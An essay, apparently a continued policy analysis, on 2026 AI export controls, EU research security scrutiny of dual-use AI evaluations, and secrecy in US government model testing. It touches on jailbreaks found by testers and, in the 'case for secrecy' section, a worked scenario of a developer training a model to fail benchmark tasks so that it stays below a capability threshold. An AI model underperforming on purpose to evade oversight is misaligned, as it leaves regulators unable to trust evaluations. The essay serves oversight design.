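| Is a license needed? | No | Usually not, unless BIS has sent a letter or another restriction applies | Usually not, with the same exceptions |

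The student's first project is the easiest. She can download the open weights, run them on the university's machines and discuss them with anyone. She should read the model's license first, because some developers call a model open but restrict its redistribution. If she retrains the model to lie and decides the new weights are too dangerous to publish, her version may become subject to the regulations.

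If a developer gives unreleased model weights to an Indian researcher in the United States, it has probably made a deemed export to India. Until November 19, the developer would also have had to consider the export control entry for model weights, which was not being enforced. That entry has been removed, so the release probably doesn't need a license unless another entry covers the weights. BIS could change that immediately by sending the developer a letter about the model. If the researcher carried the weights home on a laptop, she would be making an ordinary export. Funding rules on research security could block the project even where export law allows it.

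The developer can avoid most of this by keeping the weights on its own machine and letting her run experiments through software that returns only measurements. This works well for testing a model's outputs and actions, but researchers who need to examine its internal workings would find it restrictive, and detailed internal data might itself count as technology.

The British evaluator doesn't normally need a license because she sends questions and gets answers. The November rule doesn't affect her, since the chips are in the United States and Britain isn't one of the places whose companies it targets. Her position changes if the developer sends her source code or confidential details of how its safeguards work, because that releases technology to someone in Britain. It also changes if she asks for help with controlled equipment and the model gives her a working design. On Rozenshtein's theory,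 that answer could be an export, even though the test was meant to find out whether the model would give it. British law separately governs anything she sends back, as the EU's dual-use rules do for a partner in Paris.

None of this would have mattered under the June 12 order, which covered every foreign national regardless of location. The evaluator would have lost access both in London and on a visit to Washington.

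### Weighing security against joint testing

Export controls protect most when they cover weights. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards, run it in secret and keep it forever. If someone misuses a model on the company's servers, the company has records and can close the account. US policy in 2026 did roughly the opposite. Commerce ignored and then repealed the control on weights, but briefly banned foreigners from asking models questions. The repeal may not make theft or careless transfers much more likely, because developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights and BIS can still restrict exports of them by letter.

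Quick orders are useful when the government does not want to spend months writing a regulation, for example if a tester discovered that a public model could help amateurs shut down power stations. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. A confidential letter is faster, but outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified it.

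Such an order disrupts joint testing when it is most needed. When officials suspect a serious jailbreak, they need experts to reproduce it, determine its extent and check the fix. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Fable's safeguards and could have started at once, but most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under US law. Some of the safety researchers at American AI companies are also foreign nationals. The lost time also matters, because 18 days is more than half of the 30 days that the US government can get with a new model under Executive Order 14409.

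The order may also have changed what developers want from outside testers. Anthropic believed that a report of one narrow jailbreak had led to its product being withdrawn worldwide. Another developer might conclude that it should give outsiders less access before a launch or limit what they can report. It might instead spend longer fixing weaknesses so that there is nothing to report. Britain's institute could help show which reaction is more common by publishing how many American models it tested before release in the year before June 2026 and the year after, and how long it had to test each one.

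The government could keep its emergency power and avoid much of this damage by approving foreign evaluators in advance. The regulations already include license exceptions for exports that BIS considers safe, including one for chip manufacturing that remained after the repeal of the 2025 rule. A new exception could name the testing institutes of allied governments and stay valid when BIS restricts a model for everyone else. It would need to cover both models with their safeguards switched off and technical explanations of how those safeguards work, because evaluators depend on both and neither is public.

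## Security scrutiny of dual-use AI projects in EU research funding

The EU's Horizon Europe program tries to decide who may see dangerous results before it pays for the research, whereas the June order restricted Anthropic's models after they had gone on sale. National security experts can read a proposal and recommend limits on particular results, and these limits then become part of the grant agreement.

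Horizon Europe's rules suit most civilian science better than they suit tests of AI misuse. *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) gives the program "an exclusive focus on civil applications" and requires grantees to release their results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules and a few other limits. A project that tests whether a chatbot can help someone attack a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus has a civil purpose, but its most informative results may be the ones an attacker would want.

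The EU nevertheless asks for work in these areas. A draft of the *Horizon Europe* (2025) security program from the European Commission, the EU's executive, included a topic on generative AI for cybersecurity, and a 2026 call reposted by the website EU Funding Assistance sought proposals on bioterrorism. According to its *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), the Commission decides whether research is civil based on its intended use, so a civilian project doesn't fail just because an army might also find its results useful.

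### How a proposal goes through the procedure

The previous program, Horizon 2020, checked only proposals on topics it had marked as security-sensitive. Horizon Europe checks all proposals, starting with a questionnaire, as the Israel Innovation Authority's *Security Scrutiny* explains. Chondrogianni (2021), in *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure*, sets out the steps:

1. Self-assessment: every applicant says whether the project involves classified information, whether someone could misuse its results, and whether national restrictions or other security issues apply.
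2. Pre-screening: the funding body's staff examine the proposal if the applicant answered yes to any question, or if they notice a problem the applicant missed.
3. Screening: the Commission's home affairs department reviews every pre-screened proposal and decides whether it needs the last step.
4. Scrutiny: national security experts examine the proposal and recommend what to do.

Only proposals that score well enough to be considered for funding go beyond the first step. According to Martínez-Garcia's *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*, there are 58 national experts, who usually work for a security authority or a ministry. They don't repeat the scientific evaluation.

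Proposals on topics marked as security-sensitive go straight to scrutiny. Misiak (2026), in *Security Appraisal*, says most topics in the civil security part of the program are marked this way. That part has about €1.3 billion of an €86.1 billion budget, or 1.5 percent. Some space and computing topics are also marked, but scrutiny of an AI project elsewhere in the program probably depends on the applicant's own answers to the security questions and on whether the funder's staff spot a mistake. An applicant who thinks of chatbot transcripts as harmless text could answer no to every question in good faith.

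The experts can reach three conclusions. They may find no security concern, and the grant goes ahead without special terms. They may recommend conditions, such as security training for staff, a narrower task, limits on who sees certain results, or classification of some of them. Or they may find the proposal too sensitive to fund, which can happen because the applicants lack the skills or authorizations to handle classified information. A strong AI team might therefore need a partner with secure premises.

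The procedure can also delay a project. The regulation normally gives the funder five months after the application deadline to announce results and eight months to sign grants, but lets it exceed both limits when a proposal needs security scrutiny or an ethics assessment. Developers may replace an AI model named in a proposal before the work begins.

Experts have to make these judgments before the research has produced any results. Proposals must never contain classified information, according to *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, guidance from HaDEA, the agency that manages many of the program's health and digital grants. The Commission can check projects later and terminate any that break the security rules.

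### An AI evaluation project

In a hypothetical project that shows how the conditions work, a Dutch university leads a consortium with a Spanish cybersecurity company, a Portuguese water company, an American university and a South Korean one. They want to test whether AI models can help an attacker shut down a water supply, and whether the same models give dangerous advice about viruses.

The applicants should answer yes to the question about misuse. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2024) asks whether a project generates knowledge that criminals or terrorists could use. One of its sample cases, a study of weaknesses in airport security, is similar to what the applicants plan for a waterworks.

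Misiak lists gaps in critical infrastructure as an example of sensitive information, and suggests giving less detail or using a fake scenario. The team could follow this advice by building a simulated waterworks and doing most of its testing there. The table shows how the experts might treat the project's outputs, though they could reasonably disagree about the middle rows.

| Output | Likely status | Effect on the consortium |
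|---|---|---|
| Test software for the simulated waterworks | Public | None |
| Article with each model's overall scores | Public | None |
| Prompts that produced working attacks | Sensitive | All partners can use them, but they can't publish them |
| Transcripts with dangerous advice about viruses | Sensitive, or classified if the advice is unusually good | As above, or as below |
| Weak points that a model found in the real water network | EU Restricted | Only named partners can read them, and the project needs security staff |
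| Comparison of the models' plans with a police force's secret threat assessment | EU Confidential | As above, and the partners and staff involved need clearances |

"Sensitive" results are unclassified, but only the consortium, the funder and approved outsiders who need them can access them. The EU can therefore use an ordinary grant condition to keep unclassified university research from the public, which a US agency would find hard to do under NSDD-189.

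This status could delay a safety fix. If the team finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, it will want to tell the developer quickly. But the European Commission's *Information on security issues (Security section)* (2022), the template that grantees fill in, requires them to list everyone outside the consortium who may see a sensitive result, and they need the funder's written approval to change the list later. The team should therefore name the developers and any government testing institutes in its application.

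Classification has a greater effect on the consortium. *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) defines classification levels by the harm that disclosure could do. Disclosing EU Restricted information could disadvantage the EU or a member state, and disclosing EU Confidential information could harm their essential interests. Horizon Europe can fund work at these two levels and at the next, EU Secret, but not at EU Top Secret.

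A project with classified material must appoint a security officer and an advisory board. The board must have an odd number of members, at least three, all with suitable clearances. It reads the project's outputs as they appear and can propose a higher or lower classification. This review partly makes up for the fact that the experts had to judge the results before they existed.

From EU Confidential upward, each organization doing the classified work needs a facility clearance, and its staff need personal clearances. National authorities can add their own requirements. In the example, the Spanish company might already have clearances because of other security contracts, but the Dutch university probably would not. The university could leave the comparison with the police assessment to the company, which would also keep classified material out of the university's doctoral theses. The template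 includes a role for a "blind contributor", a partner that supplies part of a classified report but is not allowed to read the report.

The Commission, rather than the researchers, controls a classified result once a project produces it. If the water company repairs its network and the researchers want to publish the weak points, they need the Commission's permission. *Horizon Europe Security Appraisal Procedure* (November 2025), a briefing for national advisers, says that officials can revise the status of results even after a project has ended.

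### What security scrutiny doesn't decide

According to the same briefing, scrutiny protects classified information and does not cover ethics, dual use or "restrictions". Misiak's March 2026 briefing describes the purpose of scrutiny as dealing with misuse of results by criminals and terrorists. The two descriptions are consistent if the experts deal with misuse by controlling information and leave other questions to other procedures, which a project can still fail after passing security scrutiny.

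Ethics reviewers look at issues such as personal data, risks to volunteers and the use of AI itself. If the Dutch team recruited beginners to attack the simulated waterworks with a chatbot's help, the reviewers would check how the team obtained their consent. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a set of slides for applicants, leaves criminal and terrorist misuse to the security screening. Either review can delay or end a project.

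The Commission sets limits on participation earlier, in the call for proposals. Under Article 22(5) of the regulation, it can limit a call to organizations in EU countries, or in EU countries and certain others, to protect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. In exceptional cases it can also exclude foreign-controlled organizations based in the EU. The Dublin subsidiary of an American AI developer could be ineligible for such a call, even if its engineers knew the most about the model being tested.

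The rules on who can join a Horizon Europe project differ from the rules on who can read its classified results, and they could affect the two non-EU partners in opposite ways. South Korea is associated with part of the program, so its organizations can join projects in that part on much the same terms as European ones. The United States isn't associated, so the American university would normally pay its own costs, and a restricted call could exclude it altogether. But only people from countries with a security agreement with the EU can read classified results. The Commission's 2022 template lists agreements with the United States, Britain, Norway, Israel and others, but not with South Korea. Going by that list, the Korean researchers could not read the report on the real water network. The American researchers could, if the call were unrestricted and the grant named their university.

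Export control is the fourth separate check. The European Commission's older *Explanatory note on potential misuse of research* told applicants whose work involved dual-use items to check the 2009 export regulation. That regulation's successor, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, requires a license to send listed items out of the EU, including by emailing software or technical information. Most transfers within the EU need no license, so the Dutch and Spanish partners could usually exchange files without one.

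The regulation's list covers some software for breaking into computers, as well as some pathogens and related technology. The University of Malta warns its researchers that algorithms for cybersecurity can be dual-use. A collection of prompts would often fall outside the list, but an automated attack program that the team built around a model might be on it. An EU-wide general license covers most listed items sent to the United States, but not those sent to South Korea. The Korean partner might therefore have to wait for an individual license that the American partner wouldn't need.

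Controls on technology don't apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. Ron Fouchier claimed the basic-research exemption for his bird flu paper. An AI evaluation with a practical purpose, such as protecting waterworks, would have a weaker claim to that exemption. The EU has no general equivalent of the US deemed-export rule. A Korean student reading a controlled file at the Dutch university normally isn't an export, but emailing the file to Seoul is.

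### How often proposals fail

The Commission's briefings of 2021, 2025 and 2026 list the possible outcomes of scrutiny but not how often each occurs. Bordin, Hristova and Luque-Perez (2020), in *Horizon 2020-funded security research projects with dual-use potential*, surveyed projects from 2014 to 2018 for the Commission's research service. Those projects had all won funding, so the survey can't show how many proposals the experts refused.

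This makes it hard to tell whether the system is too strict or too lax. If the experts restrict results in 2 percent of the proposals they read, they barely affect open science. A rate of 60 percent would seriously limit open science, or suggest that the screening picks out the right proposals. The Commission could publish yearly totals by step, outcome and research area without revealing anything about individual projects. It could also count how many AI proposals reached the experts because staff overruled an applicant's answers, which would show how well the self-assessment works.

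### The dispute over the 2028 to 2034 program

The current law keeps civilian and defense research apart by putting about €9.5 billion for defense research in a separate program and forbidding transfers between the two budgets. It also requires the programs to avoid unnecessary duplication. Supporters of openly funding dual-use work think the separation itself causes duplication. For example, a civilian team might build software to test AI attacks on a waterworks while a defense team builds nearly the same software for a military base.

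They also argue that the separation has become too risky for Europe. The European Commission's *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a paper on rethinking dual use, cites the war on Ukraine and rapid progress in AI in the United States and China. *EU unlocks defence innovation* (2025), from the center-right EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, makes a similar case under the slogan "Time to take security seriously again".

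Opponents of the change fear that defense funding will bring tighter restrictions, so that more calls could exclude non-EU partners and more results could stay closed. Foreign universities might hesitate to join even an open project if their governments regarded the program as partly military. Some German universities have "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, and their professors would need to know whether a grant complied. The Commission's paper covers at least some of these concerns in separate parts on ethics and international collaboration.

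For AI evaluations, the fear about openness seems only partly justified. Military interest does not make an attack prompt more dangerous, and the experts can already restrict such a prompt in a civilian project. The fear about foreign partners is better justified, because the Commission can use Article 22(5) to exclude them from a whole call, including work that will be public.

The EU has already made one exception to Horizon Europe's civil focus. On November 5, 2025, Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on a package of defense measures, which Science|Business' *Explained* describes. It opened the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a scheme for start-ups, to dual-use and defense technology. The council could make such awards from June 2026 and began with a €100 million fund for defense companies, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation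 agency can support dual-use and defence*. A university team applying to an ordinary call still has to show that its project is civilian.

The Commission's proposal of July 2025 would go further and let the next program as a whole support dual-use projects (European Commission). The Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, has mostly moved in the same direction. On June 26, 2026, it agreed on a partial negotiating position (ERA-LEARN, *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*, 2026), which leaves out the budget and some wider issues (ERA Portal Austria, *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*, 2026). The consultancy Zabala says the Council's text refers to dual-use technology more explicitly than the Commission's did and adds a framework for research security.

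Parliament accepted the exception for start-ups, but that doesn't commit it to opening the whole program. University associations are also trying to change the text. CESAER (2026), which represents universities of science and technology, published its own amendments in March, supplementing a joint set from the previous December.

Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10* gave October 5, 2026 as the date of a further approval, after which the Council, Parliament and Commission could start negotiating in mid-October. The law would need to pass before summer 2027 for the program to start on January 1, 2028. The talks also depend on the EU's overall budget for the program's years, which many observers doubted would be settled by the end of 2026.

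Much will depend on whether the final law allows dual-use work in every call or only in calls labeled dual-use. If calls are labeled, the Dutch team could apply for a civilian grant and keep its foreign partners, while a team that wanted to work with an army could apply to a dual-use call. If any call could include military work, both teams would have to check each call's conditions. Negotiators could protect open projects by requiring the Commission to justify each limit on foreign participation separately, so that labeling a topic dual-use would not be enough to exclude foreign participants.

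## Whether secret government evaluations of AI models can be trusted

The EU publishes the rules its experts follow when they restrict a research project, but not how often they restrict one. The US government now discloses less than that about its newest tests of AI models. Since the summer of 2026 it has kept the benchmark, the terms for taking part and the results secret, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a verdict they can't check.

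### How the tests became secret

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, was still publicizing its work in early May. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, including in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST. It had also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro.

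On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the main role in cyber testing to the NSA and the agencies working with it on a classified benchmark. The order calls a model that crosses the benchmark's threshold a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer up to 30 days of early access before they release such a model to trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted.

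The order has two gaps. It deals only with cyber risks, so giving dangerous advice about biological viruses would not make a model a covered model. It also applies to models that a company plans to release, which leaves out those it uses only internally.

About a week later, unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted in Hindustan Times). CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. If they were right, the reason was partly a contest for control and not only concern about what the reports revealed.

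The agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But Forlini (2026) reported that companies that came to Washington on August 4 were still reviewing a draft, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Early testing didn't depend on the framework. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google had given it early access to a cybersecurity model.

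Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued four federal bodies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office soon released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from the pages except that two senior technology officials had been part of the discussion.

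### What has changed since October

The government agreed in September to produce documents, but on October 30 it refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known site that cites the government's own index of the records. The index covers 60 pages:

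| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privileged deliberations |
| Draft executive order, May 24, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

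The July 31 date supports the official's claim that a version of the framework existed by the deadline. The government's explanation for its secrecy has shifted somewhat. Before the refusal, a White House spokesperson defended keeping even unclassified material private, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The national security exemption, however, applies only to properly classified records. A judge can review the government's claim to that exemption, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it.

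CAISI, now called CAISSI, has meanwhile published some guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On November 24 it released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI.) These documents help others run tests or respond to failures, but they don't replace the reports on particular models that CAISI stopped publishing.

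The AI safety office's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move might bring the safety office more influence and money. The safety office has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year.

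President Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief. It has until about February 1, 2027 (120 days) to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. It will also examine how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

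None of these duties gives the force control of the NSA's benchmark or of CAISSI's reports. But it answers to the president and his chief of staff, a post that Stephen Miller took over from Susie Wiles in November, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*. The force's leader also runs the intelligence community, so it seems more likely to coordinate secret testing than to open it up. It could still open up the testing, though. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says its instructions include consulting consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

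### The case for secrecy

Developers can train a model on a published test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores. A developer facing the NSA's benchmark might want a lower score. Suppose the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and a model that solves at least 100 is a covered model. A new model can solve 120. If its developer obtains 50 typical tasks and trains the model to fail them, the model will solve only about 90 and stay below the threshold while keeping almost all of its hacking ability.

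A cyber test may also use unpatched security flaws. If a task involves breaking into a widely used router through such a flaw, publishing the task reveals the flaw to criminals. Even Hickok, who opposes the secret process, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

Detailed results can be sensitive too. If a report showed that one model was unusually good at attacking water systems, a hostile government could use it to choose which model to steal or jailbreak. A Semafor column argues that the tests mainly give the government a head start in understanding offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is also a reason for caution, because the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems, and it may want to exploit a flaw that a defender would want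 fixed.

Companies have their own reasons to want secrecy. The law firm Jenner & Block says in *New AI Executive Order* that the order's confidentiality protections will be critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. A company might not volunteer an unreleased model if a competitor could later request the test files.

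These arguments are strongest for test questions, unpatched flaws and company secrets, and much weaker for the rules of the process. A seven-page framework might contain technical details that would help an attacker, but a statement of how a company applies, how long the review takes and what happens if the company disagrees would normally reveal very little.

### The case against secrecy

Secret tests can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. Suppose 20 of the 200 hacking tasks don't work because of a mistake in the test software. A model that solves 99 of the 180 working tasks has solved 55 percent of them, but its official score, which counts all 200, is 49.5 percent, just below the threshold. The government would then treat the model as an ordinary one when it should have been covered. If the method were public, other testers might ask how the agency had checked that every task could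 be solved.

Companies may also have trouble contesting a decision. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out in notes on the White House text that the order doesn't say what happens if a company and the government disagree about whether a model is covered. In principle a company can decline to take part, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Commerce's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how much pressure the government can apply by other means, and a developer with large federal contracts might not want to antagonize officials.

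People outside the process can't learn from the results of secret evaluations. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made this argument in a June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that some risks were serious, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's warning to American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

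The example supports publishing that kind of report, but the US government has little reason to hide the weaknesses of a Chinese model that anyone can download. Publishing a report on an unreleased American model is harder to defend. It might expose flaws before the developer can fix them, and few people outside the company can use the information yet. Budd's argument is stronger once a model goes on sale, because businesses then have to decide whether to trust it.

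Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, is more worried about abuse of power. She told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption". An official could, for example, approve a favored company's model quickly and delay a rival's, and the rival would have no public standard to point to. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders can't see the records that could rule it out, such as each review's start and end dates.

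Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She also doubts that many foreign governments will accept the NSA's word that an American model is safe to use.

The companies don't clearly take either side. OpenAI has pressed for CAISI, a civilian tester, to keep its powers and get more resources, according to Hindustan Times, but that isn't the same as asking it to publish. Anthropic called for a transparent process after the government restricted its models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worries more about delay and has warned that overzealous testing could hinder innovation, whoever runs it.

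The Semafor column offers the administration a different defense, that the science of testing is too immature for the government to have much worth hiding. If so, that is a reason to publish the methods, because an immature test needs more outside criticism than one that has worked for years.

### Evidence from wartime patents

The best evidence on how official secrecy affects later research comes from patents. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on about 11,200 patent applications during the Second World War. Each order halted work on the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and officials lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

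Some technical fields had many orders and others had few, so Gross could examine how firms' patenting changed in the fields where they had received orders. Firms shifted away from those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended. Secrecy also held back both commercial use of the inventions and later inventions that built on them. It does seem to have achieved its purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view. Gross returned to the subject in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023).

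Two differences suggest that secret AI evaluations would do less harm than the secrecy orders on these patents. A secrecy order could stop a firm from profiting from its own invention, which gave it a strong reason to change fields, whereas CAISSI's staff get paid whether or not their reports appear. Outside researchers can also test most commercial models themselves once the models go on sale.

On the other hand, delay matters more in AI. A radar patent published three years late could still be useful in 1945, but a report on a model's weaknesses published that late would describe a product that hardly anyone uses. Government testers also see models before release and with their safeguards off. Most outsiders can't, so nobody else can fully replace the findings that government testers don't publish. Gross's work therefore gives good reason to expect that secrecy does lasting harm, but it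 can't be used to estimate the size of that harm in AI.

### Publishing part of an evaluation

An agency can keep its test questions secret and still publish its methods and results. James Sanders, another researcher at the Center for a New American Security, notes in his comments on the White House order that evaluators often do this. He finds it unusual to classify the whole process.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, is a recent example of an evaluation with private data. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale told FedScoop that it had tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right, and that the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. The published results show that models across the industry are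 weak at refusing dangerous questions, without revealing the questions. In July, NIST started a testbed that also uses data developers can't see, beginning with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

The same approach could work for the classified cyber benchmark:

| Part of the evaluation | What it could give away | What the agency could publish |
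|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Material to train on, working attacks | A few retired examples |
| Unpatched flaws | Ways into real systems | Details after the flaw is fixed |
| Scoring method | Usually little | All of it, before testing starts |
| Threshold | A score to stay just below | The threshold, or a description of the ability it represents |
| Result for an unreleased model | Company plans and weak points | The result, once the model is on sale |
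| Trusted partners | Targets for hackers, customer lists | Their number and the rules for choosing them |

The threshold is the hardest of these to judge. A developer that knows the threshold score can stop improving its model's hacking skills just below it, or hide some of them. But if the threshold is secret, the agency can change it without anyone noticing. Sanders points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as the technology spreads, while a rising one covers only the most advanced. The agency could say which kind it uses and announce each change without revealing the number.

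Another option is to publish a summary, preferably one written separately for the public, with secret material left for an addendum. This is the approach preferred in the executive order on classification. It is better than redacting a document, because an agency can redact until the document is useless, as the 132 pages show. In a useful summary, the government might disclose that it tested a model for 24 days with its safeguards off, that three of the 200 tasks turned out to be faulty, and that the model exceeded the threshold with or without those three. These details would not help an attacker much.

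Outsiders with security clearances could check the parts that have to stay secret. Federally funded research centers are one candidate, though most of those proposed depend on the Pentagon. Congress could instead ask the Government Accountability Office, which doesn't answer to the president, to audit a sample of evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund independent evaluators, because companies now run their own safety tests or choose who does. Any reviewers would need the right to publish an unclassified statement when they found a serious fault, because otherwise the public couldn't tell whether their silence meant they had found none.

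### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government tester can publish a fair amount while keeping its questions private. In May 2024, then called the AI Safety Institute, it released results for five leading models. It reported that some matched people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and that basic jailbreaks worked on all five. It identified the models only by colors such as red and purple, so readers learned about the state of the technology but couldn't tell which product to avoid.

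The institute has named models in other reports. In late 2024, it and the American office that later became CAISI tested two American models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and both governments published the methods and results. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can build similar tests and check it for faults.

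The British institute still withholds a good deal. It has said that it keeps some details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it depends on companies' cooperation for early access to models. Outsiders can't tell how many results it has left out, or whether a company asked it to. It could partly address this by publishing, each year, how many models it tested and how many reports it released.

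Funding may explain some of the difference between the two countries. CAISI, the American office, gets about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News, and preparing a safe public version of a sensitive report takes staff time. But CAISI published reports on the same budget until June, so a lack of money can't explain why it stopped.

### Testing without exchanging secrets

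Much of the mistrust between a government and a developer arises because neither wants to hand over what an evaluation may require, whether the developer's model weights or the agency's test questions. CAISI has been working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source privacy software, on a way to run an evaluation in which neither side sees the other's data.

One way to do this uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A test could work like this:

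1. The agency and the developer agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may report, such as one score for each type of attack.
2. They load the program into the enclave.
3. The computer's chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the program and signs it. Both sides check that it matches the program they approved, because changing even one line would change the fingerprint.
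4. The developer encrypts its weights and the agency encrypts its questions and answers. Each uses a key that only that enclave can unlock.
5. Inside the enclave, the program unlocks both, puts the questions to the model and grades the answers.
6. The program sends out the agreed scores and erases everything else.

The agency and the developer might both learn that the model solved 62 percent of the tasks, without the agency ever having the model's weights or the developer ever seeing the questions.

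The scores can still leak information if the developer runs the test many times. It could submit a version of its model that knows only about routers and use the drop in score to estimate how many questions concern routers. The agency can prevent most of this by limiting runs and rounding the scores. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a flaw in the chip could expose everything. An enclave isn't automatically approved for classified information, so the agency might still have to put the machine in a secure building.

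A grading program can easily check whether a model got into a simulated network, but it can't reliably judge a long answer about an unfamiliar technique. If an expert has to read the answer, the model's output has to leave the enclave, and the expert may need a clearance. The method therefore works better for cyber tasks with a clear result than for open-ended advice about weapons.

Testing inside an enclave also helps the agency and the developer more than the public, because it doesn't fix bad questions. But the fingerprints could help outsiders too. Before testing began, the agency could publish a fingerprint of its secret benchmark, which would reveal nothing about the questions. An auditor with a clearance could later examine the benchmark and check that the agency had used the same questions for every company. A fingerprint of the weights would also let her check whether the developer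 had released the same model the government tested.
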